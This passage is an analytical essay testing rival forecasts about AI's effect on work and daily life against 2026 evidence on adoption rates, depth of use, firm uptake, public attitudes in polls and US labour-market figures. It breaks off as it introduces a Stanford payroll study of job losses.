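Both camps expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most work. They looked for short-term forecasts on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. So a calm 2026 cannot show which camp is right.

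Korinek and colleagues likewise write that weak effects on jobs so far fit both a future of modest change and the very beginning of an extreme one. Their scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and separate mostly after 2027, partly because the economists chose different end points for 2030 and drew smooth curves to them. The model therefore shows that a quiet 2026 is compatible with a dramatic 2030, but it gives no reason to expect a dramatic 2030. It also contains no threshold at which change suddenly speeds up. Anthropic says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, and the model leaves out the feedback that could make such improvement explosive.

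### Whether a calm year can count against it

Both calm and disruption can seem to support these arguments, since calm can be read as a sign that the losses are hidden or the threshold still lies ahead, and disruption as a sign that the break has begun. Mowshowitz complained that people treat the absence of a singularity so far as evidence that it won't hit hard, and wrote that this "doesn't bear on the question at all".

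Early calm should lower a reader's confidence in the threshold argument unless the reader saw no chance of early upheaval. For example, a reader might think the threshold argument and the slow-change view equally likely, and that the threshold argument implies a one-in-five chance of obvious upheaval by the end of 2026 while slow change implies none. If 2026 ends calmly, that reader should lower the probability of the threshold argument from 50% to about 44%. Three more calm years at the same odds would lower it to 29%. Someone who saw no chance of early upheaval can ignore the calm, but can't cite it as evidence that upheaval is coming.

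Amodei's forecast is harder to test because its dates have moved. His first window ran from May 2026 to May 2030. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he again said one to five years, which moved the end to January 2031. He also changed the verb, saying that AI would "disrupt" half of those jobs. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026) reports that in May Amodei said the human share of a job expands as AI does the rest, and that in June he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Either plentiful work or mass unemployment would match something he said in those two months.

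Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no material effect of AI on American unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June 2026. He did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. Amodei's prediction could still come true, since its original window runs until 2030, but McCrory's assessment makes it look unlikely to happen early in that window.

The end of 2026 is late enough to test the unevenness argument. The argument should lose support if records show that workers in exposed occupations, including the young and the self-employed, have kept up with similar workers elsewhere in jobs, hours and pay. McCrory found some evidence of this, since unemployment had not worsened for workers in the jobs that Claude automates most, compared with other workers. Defenders can answer that such a comparison misses graduates who never got a first job, and McCrory noted weaker hiring of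 young workers in exposed roles. Anthropic had accepted the same point in its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026).

That is a fair answer if its defenders name the group in advance. Some occupation is always shrinking, so anyone who picks the group afterwards will find one that fits. The defenders also need to show that the group did worse than expected from its earlier trend, and that AI was the reason.

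The threshold argument is harder to test in 2026, because its condition has not been met. McCrory says there is no occupation in the Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task. The strongest evidence against the argument would be an occupation in which AI could do every task cheaply and reliably while employers kept hiring people at the old rate. Defenders could reply that AI must still be unable to do some part of the job, since employers are still hiring. That reply would be circular unless researchers measured what AI can do separately from what employers decide.

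Both camps in the Asterisk essay expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, yet in 2026 it solved famous problems in mathematics, and ordinary life went on. This is some evidence against the idea that large effects follow quickly once AI reaches a high level of ability. A defender of that idea can answer that proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, which also includes choosing problems, teaching and persuading colleagues.

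Mowshowitz attributes the calm to people not knowing how to use AI fully. That explanation would also be wrong if people have learned to use AI far more fully since mid-2025 but scams, cyberattacks and productivity have barely changed. He could answer that the tools improved faster than people learned to use them. To check that, researchers would have to track how people's use of a single model changed over time, because comparing users of successive models would mix the effects of learning with those of better models.

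Korinek and colleagues offer a more practical test by tying each scenario to quantities that can be tracked before unemployment moves. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people used it about 10% of the time when doing those tasks. In the extreme scenario, these figures reach 50% and 60% by 2030. If both are still near their 2026 levels at the end of 2027, only two years will remain for that scenario to happen.

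## How quickly and how deeply people and firms took up AI

By May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, about 62% of working-age Americans used generative AI. Some researchers conclude that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Sceptics can answer that a chatbot takes a minute to try, so Americans may have tried AI unusually fast without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view and expect deep use to lag far behind access. Both sides can accept the 62% figure but disagree about how often those people use AI and how much of their work they do with it.

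### Against the PC and the internet

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimate adoption from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Its method mirrors the government's monthly employment survey, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Employed people answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a second question about use outside work. People without a job answer one general question. The economists count anyone who says yes as a user, however rarely they use it.

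Researchers compare the uptake of AI with that of earlier technologies by measuring use a similar number of years after each one's first mass-market product. For the PC that product is IBM's 1981 model, and for generative AI it is ChatGPT. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) reported the original result in the Harvard Crimson, which was that 39.4% of working-age Americans used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the PC after three.

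AI's lead over the PC was much smaller at work than in overall use. The working-paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimated that 23% of employed people had used AI for work in the previous week, and concluded that it had spread as fast as the PC. The version published in *Management Science* (2026) raised that estimate to 27% and the estimate of overall use in late 2024 to 45%, and concluded that AI had spread faster than the PC at work too. Since a revision of four points could change the conclusion, the evidence that workplaces took up AI unusually quickly is fairly weak. The evidence about overall use is much stronger.

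In Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the adoption rate rose every quarter, from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026. The last quarter's gain of 3.9 points was the largest by a small margin. In the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of employed people using generative AI for work dipped to 31.0% in late 2024 and then rose to 45.2%.

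The comparison with the PC favours AI partly because chatbots are easier to start using. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, and someone had to buy it, find room for it and learn to run it. A person can use a chatbot for free on a phone and internet connection they already have, because the slower spread of computers and internet access had already happened. Survey answers also reflect different levels of commitment. A person who says yes to a pollster in 2026 may have only asked a chatbot for one recipe, whereas a yes in 1984 usually meant that somebody had spent a lot of money on a computer.

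New technologies have been spreading faster for a century, so one way to judge AI's speed is to compare it with that trend. Epoch AI calculated in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that technologies took around 40 years to reach 70% of American households in 1900 and around 17 in 2000. If that trend had continued, a technology launched in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10% and ten and a half to reach 30%. Just under two years after ChatGPT's launch, 10% of Americans were using it weekly, and about six months later 30% were.

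ChatGPT's adoption is far ahead of the trend, but most of the older technologies were appliances that households had to buy. Epoch AI also counted households for those technologies and individuals for ChatGPT. Other free software is a fairer comparison. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram or Netflix, but Epoch AI names two plausible exceptions, the social network Threads and the phone game Pokémon Go, for which it had to count downloads. Pokémon Go spread quickly without transforming the economy, so a fast start is weak evidence that a technology will matter.

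However, low cost does not explain why people kept using AI. Nearly 90% of American users say they use generative AI every week, according to *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page that compares several surveys. That share would be far lower if most people had tried a chatbot once and lost interest.

### How often people use it

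The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that only about a quarter of generative AI users use it every day. If 62% of working-age adults are users, about 15% of working-age adults use it daily.

In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults of all ages, 49% said they used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% of adults used them daily, including 4% who did so almost constantly. By these figures, about half of chatbot users use them daily, twice the share that Stanford reports. People may overstate their use, and "daily" can mean either most days or every day.

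A March poll by Ipsos (2026), conducted with Epoch AI, found that 50% of American adults had used an AI service in the past week. Of those users, 34% had used one on a single day, 49% on two to five days, and 16% on six or seven days. About 62% said they had used it only "a little" even on their heaviest day. In early 2026, then, the typical user used AI a little on a few days of the week.

That may have changed quickly. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. A poll of about 2,000 people, like the March one, can easily be off by two points but is very unlikely to be off by eleven. This is the best evidence so far that people are using AI more deeply as well as in larger numbers.

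Other surveys give it uneven support. SSRS (2026), another polling company, found that weekly chatbot use rose from 52% of adults in February to 65% in May. That would mean more than 35 million new weekly users in three months, which is hard to reconcile with the four-point rise in Bick, Blandin and Deming's series over the same quarter. In YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share of Americans who use AI to write at least once a week rose more slowly, from 12% to 17% in about a year.

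Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* reports that frequent chatbot use has been flat since November 2025, at just under six in ten of the people who know the tools. The number of frequent users could still have grown if more people came to know the tools.

The share of US employees who used AI at work at all rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in February 2026, according to Gallup polls reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The share who used it a few times a week or more rose from 11% to 28%, and 13% used it daily in February 2026. Frequent users were about half of all users at the start and slightly more than half at the end. Almost all the growth in frequent use therefore came from the increase in users rather than from existing users using AI more often.

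A later Gallup figure is lower than these would suggest. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly, but Gallup had already found in February that the same share used it several times a week. The later figure comes from a two-year study that Gallup ran with two non-profit groups, so some of the interviews may be older than the October 2026 publication date.

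Working time is the best measure of depth. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate that workers used generative AI during 6.3% of all working hours in May 2026. In a 40-hour week, that averages two and a half hours per worker, or about five and a half hours for each of the 45% who use AI at work.

This share of hours is higher than the 0.5% to 3.5% Narayanan assumed, and near the top of the 1% to 7% range that Bick, Blandin and Deming published for late 2024. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts the series, says the share is rising slowly. These are people's own estimates of their time, and few people track how many minutes they spend with a chatbot.

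Company records could avoid that problem, but firms publish few of them. Epoch AI based one estimate on a statement by Altman, who said in October 2024 that OpenAI's systems were processing fifty times as much text as they had less than a year earlier. The number of ChatGPT users had at most roughly tripled, so text per user may have grown as much as twentyfold. Some of that growth could come from longer replies, or from businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software.

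### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of the share of Americans who use AI range from about half to about two-thirds, partly because pollsters ask different people about different things. NORC, a research organisation that polls a national panel, asks about AI in personal life. The Census Bureau asked in June 2025 whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, and USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarises the answers.

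| Source | Date | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | Adults aged 18–64 | Any current use, at work or elsewhere | 62% |
| SSRS | May 2026 | All adults | A chatbot, weekly | 65% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | All adults | An AI service in the past week | 50% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | All adults | Any use of chatbots | 49% |
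| Tech Newsday, on Gallup's poll | February 2026 | Employees | Any use at work | 50% |
| NORC | November 2025 | All adults | Any use in personal life | 62% |
| USAFacts | June 2025 | All adults | Anyone in the household, past two months | 57% |

Age explains much of the gap between Pew's 49% adoption figure and Bick, Blandin and Deming's 62%. Only 23% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots, and the economists don't survey that age group. Without it, Pew's figure rises to roughly 56%, close to the 58% the economists found in the same month, February 2026.

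Survey results also depend on the period the question covers. In the economists' own survey, 45% of employed people said in the second quarter of 2026 that they used AI for their job, but just under four in ten had used it for work in the past week, according to Poleg. Someone who uses a chatbot for work once a month can answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

People may also overlook the AI in search engines, although 60% of adults in Pew's survey said they read AI search summaries, more than use chatbots. Ipsos shows people a list of named services, including Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, which probably reminds some of them of services they would otherwise forget. That could be why Ipsos's figure for use in a single week is as high as Pew's for any use at all.

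Finally, the way pollsters recruit people may matter as much as it did in Pew's tests of opt-in samples. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), an online survey weighted to match registered voters, 60% of 5,660 people had used AI in the past week. Three months later, the figure was 50% in a probability sample that Ipsos drew for Epoch AI. Adoption is unlikely to have fallen by ten points that winter, because Bick, Blandin and Deming's series rose from 56% to 58%. Differences between registered voters and other adults may explain part of the gap, but its size is a reason to trust the lower figure.

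Changes in question wording make trends harder to follow. Before 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. Epoch AI and Ipsos revised their questions when they began a monthly poll in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the scale now stops at "5 or more days", so the new poll cannot extend Edelman's count of people who use AI on six or seven days a week. Differences between the August and October figures may reflect the new questions rather than a change in how people use AI.

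### Firms

A smaller share of firms than of workers report using AI. In a Census Bureau survey covering businesses of every size, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting, between November 2025 and January 2026 (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Large firms were more likely to use AI, so the firms that used it employed 32% of workers in the businesses covered.

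About 57% of firms that adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Bonney and colleagues also found that workers in 23% of firms used AI for tasks such as writing and searching for information. In about two-thirds of those firms, they used it for three tasks or fewer. Some workers use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and some firms have adopted AI that their workers do not use for such tasks. Adoption reached 50% to 60% only among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

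Firms expected overall adoption to rise from 18% to 22% within six months, by about mid-2026. That would be a quick increase, but nearly four in five firms would still not be using AI.

Executives give a much higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares the Census result with a November 2025 survey of senior business leaders. According to the leaders, 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI, and 54% at firms that use large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The equivalent Census figure, also weighted by employment, is 32%. Allen thinks the gap exists mainly because the surveys sample and count different things. He adds that people may differ in how much use they think is worth reporting, and that some may want to seem up to date.

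Allen also notes that the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025. Under the old method, adoption had grown by 68% in the year to September. Because the method changed, combining the 18% figure with the earlier data would give the wrong growth rate.

Executives' forecasts are evidence against the idea that deep use of AI is just a matter of time. Between May and July 2026, researchers asked senior executives in seven countries what their firms would be using in three years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in most of the countries, executives expected fewer firms to use generative AI, with the largest falls in the United States, Britain and Germany. But they expected to use more of every other kind of AI, including robotics and machine learning for data processing.

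Executives may have been disappointed by trials that achieved little, which would support the view that AI has mostly been a quick experiment. They may also expect generative AI to become part of ordinary software, so that nobody lists it separately. Stanford's figures don't show which reason applies. Executives can also be wrong, and their employees seem to be moving in the opposite direction. Workplace use was still rising in two of the three surveys that Stanford tracks, although it had fallen in the third, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues.

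### Rich and poor users

ChatGPT had about 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI's figure for November 2026 was 1.2 billion, or about one in seven people worldwide if each user is a different person. The share of users who paid fell from 5.5% at the start of 2024 to 4% in April 2025. People who don't pay mostly get weaker models or tight limits on the best ones, so most users had access to something well short of the frontier.

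A country's rank in AI use can depend on whether researchers ask firms or individuals, so neither measure alone shows how widely the country has adopted AI. In Stanford's comparison of seven countries, American firms report the highest use and firms in Mexico and South Africa the lowest, though executives expect these gaps to narrow. But Stanford HAI's ranking of whole populations places the United States 24th.

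People with higher incomes are more likely to use AI, even though basic chatbots are free. In Pew's survey, 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, against 66% of upper-income adults. Census data reported by USAFacts show a wider gap, from 40% of households with incomes under $25,000 to 77% of those with $150,000 or more, though the question covers the whole household, so larger households are more likely to answer yes. Work may be part of the reason, since a chatbot is more useful to someone whose job consists of writing and analysis than to someone who cleans offices. Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that employees who use AI are more likely than others to have good jobs already.

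Price now rarely stops people from using AI, which is the clearest difference from the PC. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten people who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how. Only 5% of these non-users thought they were highly likely to use one within a year, and another 16% somewhat likely. If both groups started and nobody else did, use among adults would rise from 49% to about 60%. Further growth would have to come from people who currently say they don't want AI, or from AI that reaches them inside other products.

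### Taken up or only tried

The evidence supports Bick, Blandin and Deming on how widely AI spread. People took up generative AI faster than the PC or the internet, and most of them kept using it, so saying they "only tried" it is too dismissive. On how deeply people and firms used AI, the evidence up to early 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Most users used it lightly, most adopting firms used it in a few functions, and people used it in about one working hour in sixteen. The main evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor is Edelman's finding that near-daily use more than doubled by August, which rests on one pair of polls.

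Repeatedly measuring how much working time involves generative AI would settle whether it has spread deeply as well as quickly. It will have done so if it plays a part in 15% or more of working hours by the end of 2027 and most adopting firms use it in more than three functions. If adoption rises to 75% while both of those measures stay near their present levels, Americans will have tried AI far faster than they changed how they work.

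## Whether people say AI has changed their lives

Altman thinks most people are already used to AI, Mowshowitz doubts it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to feel hurried even though their daily lives change little. People can get used to a change only after they notice it, so polls can show whether people say AI has transformed their lives and whether they have since adjusted to it.

### Ipsos's yearly question

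Most years since 2021, Ipsos has asked adults in about thirty countries whether they agree that AI products and services have "profoundly changed my daily life" in the past three to five years. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), an average of 54% agreed across 32 countries. The share was 85% in China, 36% in the United States and about 33% in Germany.

About half of adults in international surveys say AI has changed their lives, but the share was almost as high before ChatGPT existed. Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* reports that half of adults in 28 countries said this in December 2021. The average was 49% in 2023 and 52% in 2025. In the United States, about 36% agreed in December 2021, and between 34% and 39% agreed in each of the four surveys from 2023 to 2026. Meanwhile, the share of Americans using chatbots doubled from 20% to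 40% between 2023 and 2025, according to Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026).

People getting used to AI could produce this pattern, but the American share never rose, so there is no sign of a shock that they adapted to. Americans could have felt a shock and adapted before Ipsos's next survey, but that came only six months after ChatGPT's launch.

The question probably measures much more than the effect of chatbots. "Products and services using AI" includes film recommendations, maps and voice assistants, all of which people had before 2022. The answers also depend on whether people recognise AI when they use it. In Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), 76% of Indonesians said they knew which products use AI and 72% said AI had profoundly changed their lives, compared with 35% and 31% of Belgians. The period the question covers also moves forward each year, so someone whose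 habits changed in 2019 could truthfully agree in 2023 and disagree in 2026.

Comparisons between countries need even more care. Ipsos warns that its online samples in Brazil, Indonesia, Thailand, South Africa and ten other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. These samples probably overstate how many people report profound change, since 54% of upper-income people reported it in 2023, compared with 45% of lower-income people. Ipsos also gives each country equal weight in its average, whatever its population. In 2023 it interviewed only about 500 people in each of about half the countries, which gives a margin of error of about five points either way.

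A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which asked people in many countries whether they felt more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, gives some idea of which of Ipsos's national results to trust. Only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, which fits the 69% who told Ipsos (2025) that AI products excited them. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, one of the highest shares in the survey, yet Ipsos found more Brazilians excited (57%) than nervous (46%). The two surveys asked different questions, but Ipsos's online sample of Brazilians also leans towards educated city-dwellers, which would produce such a gap.

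*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,505 American adults that Elon University ran in May 2026. In that survey, 18% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, half the share who agreed with Ipsos's statement. Another 45% expected it to do so within five years, and 16% thought it never would. Ipsos counts people who only "somewhat" agree, so Elon's 18% is probably the better estimate of how many Americans feel that AI has transformed their days.

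### What people expected in 2023

Ipsos also asks whether AI will profoundly change people's lives in the next three to five years. Comparing the mid-2023 answers with the change people reported in 2026 gives a small test of the public's forecasts. Ipsos interviewed different people each time, so the test applies to countries, not individuals. It excludes India, where Ipsos conducted most of its 2023 interviews face to face.

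In all 29 countries that can be compared, fewer people reported profound change in 2026 than had expected it in 2023, by an average of about 14 points. Ipsos's 2023 report also lists how much each answer had changed since December 2021, so it is possible to work out what people expected before ChatGPT.

| Country | Expected profound change, December 2021 | Expected it, mid-2023 | Reported it, 2026 |
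|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46% | 57% | 36% |
| Great Britain | 46% | 58% | 35% |
| Germany | 44% | 56% | 33% |
| South Africa | 72% | 70% | 67% |

In the three richer countries, expectations that AI would change people's lives rose by 11 or 12 points after ChatGPT appeared, but reports of such change did not rise to match. People who had never used a chatbot overestimated the change by about ten points, and after six months of ChatGPT they overestimated it by more than twenty. South Africans' expectations were the most accurate, though their three-point gap from 2023 is within the margin of error.

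It is early to judge the 2023 forecast, which runs to mid-2028. The December 2021 forecast period ends soon, and the forecast still looks too high in all four countries. Elon's respondents may also be expecting too much change. If they are right, AI will heavily influence the routines of 63% of Americans by 2031, up from 18%. In 2023, Americans expected a rise of 23 points on Ipsos's question, but by 2026 they had reported a rise of only two. However, AI in 2031 may be far more capable than anything people used between 2023 and 2026.

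The average share of people expecting profound change was 66% in both 2023 and 2026, so many people still thought the big change was a few years away. Altman could say that a change looks profound in advance and ordinary once it has happened, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the change has not happened yet. The Ipsos results cannot show which explanation is right because the question did not cover what had changed.

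### Personal benefit and worry about everyone else

Americans who use chatbots are more likely to say AI has helped them than harmed them. In the Elon survey, 52% of users said AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills and 5% said it had worsened it. For written communication the figures were 49% and 6%, and for critical thinking 42% and 8%. Users also said they often felt curious (45%), anxious (13%) or obsolete (7%) when thinking about AI. Nearly half said a chatbot had played a role in managing a medical condition, and about a third said the same of a career change.

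People were much more pessimistic when Rainie and Anderson asked about others. Among adults, 69% said AI would weaken bonds between people, and 64% agreed that it would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. Only 8% of users thought AI had worsened their own critical thinking, but 55% of adults were not confident that other people would still be able to think critically.

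Users may be judging themselves too favorably, since someone whose reasoning has got worse would find it hard to notice. Among users, 51% said they were being lazy or taking shortcuts at least some of the time, and about 39% said they were coming to depend on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. People who found chatbots useless or upsetting may also have stopped using them, in which case Elon did not count them as users.

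People are also more hopeful about their own jobs than about the national job market. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 38% of workers across 30 countries expected AI to improve their job and 16% expected AI to make it worse. By comparison, 31% expected AI to improve their country's job market and 35% expected AI to make it worse. The results were almost the same in 2023, when chatbots were new. Both beliefs can be true, since an accountant may find the work more pleasant with AI while a new graduate can't find accounting work. Ipsos asks only employed people about their own job, so that question leaves out the unemployed graduate.

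Americans are less positive about AI's effect on their own lives when asked about the future. Pew Research Center (2026) found that more adults expected AI to have a negative than a positive effect on them personally, and the same was true of society. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, while 34% thought it would do more good than harm. Elon asked users what AI had done for them so far, whereas Pew and Quinnipiac asked all adults, including people who don't use it, what it would do. Many Americans seem content with the chatbots they have now but worried about how AI will affect them in the future.

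### The rise in worry

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the whole series. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

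Worry rose in other countries too. Ipsos surveyed 24 countries in both December 2021 and mid-2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Across those countries, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose by 12 points, while the share who said AI had profoundly changed their lives rose by only one point.

The steady American total hides opposite movements by age.

| Age | Mainly concerned, 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
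|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |

People aged 50 to 64 are the age group that seems most to be getting used to AI, since their concern jumped and then fell by 12 points. Concern rose among adults under 30, and in 2026 a majority of them were mainly concerned for the first time. Most of them use chatbots, so familiarity has not reassured them. Pew found that they were as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as to say chatbots helped it. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next twenty years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 64% to 71%.

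Poll results on mood depend heavily on wording. In November 2026, Max Roser, the founder of the website Our World in Data, compared five American surveys that used probability samples. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found that wording changed how many people gave each answer, but negative answers always outnumbered positive ones. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people took it, and only 9% chose the positive answer in Pew's survey and in one by Gallup. A March poll by Quinnipiac offered only "more harm" or "more good", and 55% chose harm and 34% good. When Ipsos asked in October whether AI was good or bad for society, 17% of Americans said "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good".

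Roser provides good evidence that negative views outnumber positive ones in the United States. The evidence that worry was still growing in late 2026 is weaker. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good hardly changed between March and September, and the share of adults who told Pew they were concerned was only two points higher in June than a year before. Pew also found a much smaller gap between the parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans mainly concerned. Republicans may be nearly as likely as Democrats to worry about AI, but worry less intensely.

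Americans' clearest opinion about AI is that it is developing too fast. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% thought so, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted American AI companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

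### Why people use what they distrust

About half of Americans use AI and about half are mainly worried about it, but the two groups must overlap somewhat. Non-users are probably more worried on average, yet under-30s, who include many of the keenest users, have become more worried every year since 2024. Ipsos also notes that people who say AI excites them often also say it makes them nervous.

A person can also benefit from using AI while disliking what happens when everybody uses it. A copywriter might save an hour a day with a chatbot and still fear that chatbots will ruin copywriting. Since giving up the chatbot wouldn't save the trade, the copywriter could sensibly keep using it while telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. This explanation fits the Elon results well, where users were contented and forecasts were gloomy, but none of these surveys asked people whether they reasoned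 this way.

Some users deal with their distrust of chatbots by checking the answers. In the Elon survey, 66% of users said they checked a chatbot's answers against other sources, and 51% said they had stopped using a particular chatbot because it performed badly. Even so, 73% said they followed AI recommendations at least sometimes.

Much of the distrust is of the people in charge of AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Ipsos found in 2025 that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among 30 countries, against 81% in Singapore. Low trust in government doesn't always go with nervousness about AI, though it could explain why Americans feel worse about AI than Singaporeans. Only 32% of Japanese people trusted their government on AI, yet Japan was the least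 nervous country in the survey. Indians trusted theirs twice as much as Americans did and were just as nervous. Ipsos thinks economic hopes matter more, because the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where people expect it to help the national economy.

Trust in AI is higher in countries where more employees use it. In a 2025 University of Melbourne survey reported by Stanford HAI, more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, and similar shares trusted it. In most European and North American countries, about half used it regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it. Heavy use combined with low trust is therefore found mostly in richer countries. However, the survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than Nigerians in general.

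### Used to it, or uneasy

In the United States and much of Europe, people's own reports support the normalcy prediction. Few Americans say AI heavily influences their routine, and fewer people in rich countries report profound change than had expected it. In parts of Asia, most people report profound change and seem to like it. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 80% of Indonesians were excited about AI products and 43% were nervous. The online samples probably make these results look too positive, but Indonesians still come closer than Americans to Altman's picture of a large change that people accept calmly.

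The evidence for adaptation is much weaker. If Americans had adapted to a shock, some measure should have risen and then fallen back. The share reporting profound change never rose, and the share who were mainly concerned rose and stayed up. Adults aged 50 to 64 are the exception, and under-30s are moving in the opposite direction. Chatbot users do seem relaxed about the tools themselves, which supports Altman's point that people soon treat a new ability as routine, but people can get used to a tool and still be uneasy about where it may lead.

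The American results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account best. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, yet they expect it to reach their own work slowly. In forecasts that Stanford HAI cites, the American public expected generative AI to assist only 10% of working hours by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that people would feel rushed while little changed. They attributed this feeling to the pressure to keep up with new tools, but the polls suggest that fears about jobs and distrust of AI companies also matter.

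Rainie and Anderson's survey can't be used to test the argument that AI has affected people unevenly, because the 18% of Americans who say AI heavily influences their routine could include both a programmer who enjoys working with AI agents and an illustrator who has lost most of her clients.

Only surveys that follow the same people over time can show whether those people have adapted. Adaptation would be the better explanation if people who once reported a large change stopped reporting it and became less worried, while using AI as much as before. If under-30s keep using AI more and their concern is still above 50% in 2028, long familiarity has not made them comfortable with it. Ipsos's mid-2028 results will also complete the test of the 2023 forecasts. If about 57% of Americans report profound change, Americans were right in 2023 about how much AI would change their lives, and the change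 took the full five years.

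## What happened to jobs

Most American adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs, yet only 4% of the workforce was unemployed in November 2026. Some economists conclude that the labour market has absorbed AI so far, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Others think AI has already made certain careers harder to enter, and that national averages don't show the damage because it falls on a small group. Both sides have good data, but the data cover different groups of people.

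### The national figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. A change that small could easily be chance, because the government's survey of employers can reliably detect a monthly change only if it exceeds about 122,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official report for October. Job growth had been slow, averaging 48,000 a month over the previous year, but unemployment had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March. Unemployment would have to more than double to reach the bottom of the range that Amodei warned about.

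The unemployment rate can fall when people stop looking for work, because the bureau counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they have looked in the past four weeks or are waiting for an employer to recall them. The rate fell in November because about 178,000 people left the workforce, which shrank by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" because employers were competing for fewer available workers. But some of those who left may have given up, since six million people outside the workforce said in October that they wanted a job.

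Office work overall has not collapsed. Professional and business services, a category that includes technical firms, head offices and temporary staffing agencies, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October 2026. Only 2.6% of people with a bachelor's degree were unemployed, but that figure covers people aged 25 and over, so it leaves out most new graduates, who are the main subject of dispute.

### How the payroll study works

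*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), is the best-known evidence that job losses are concentrated. They first published it in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data to June 2026.

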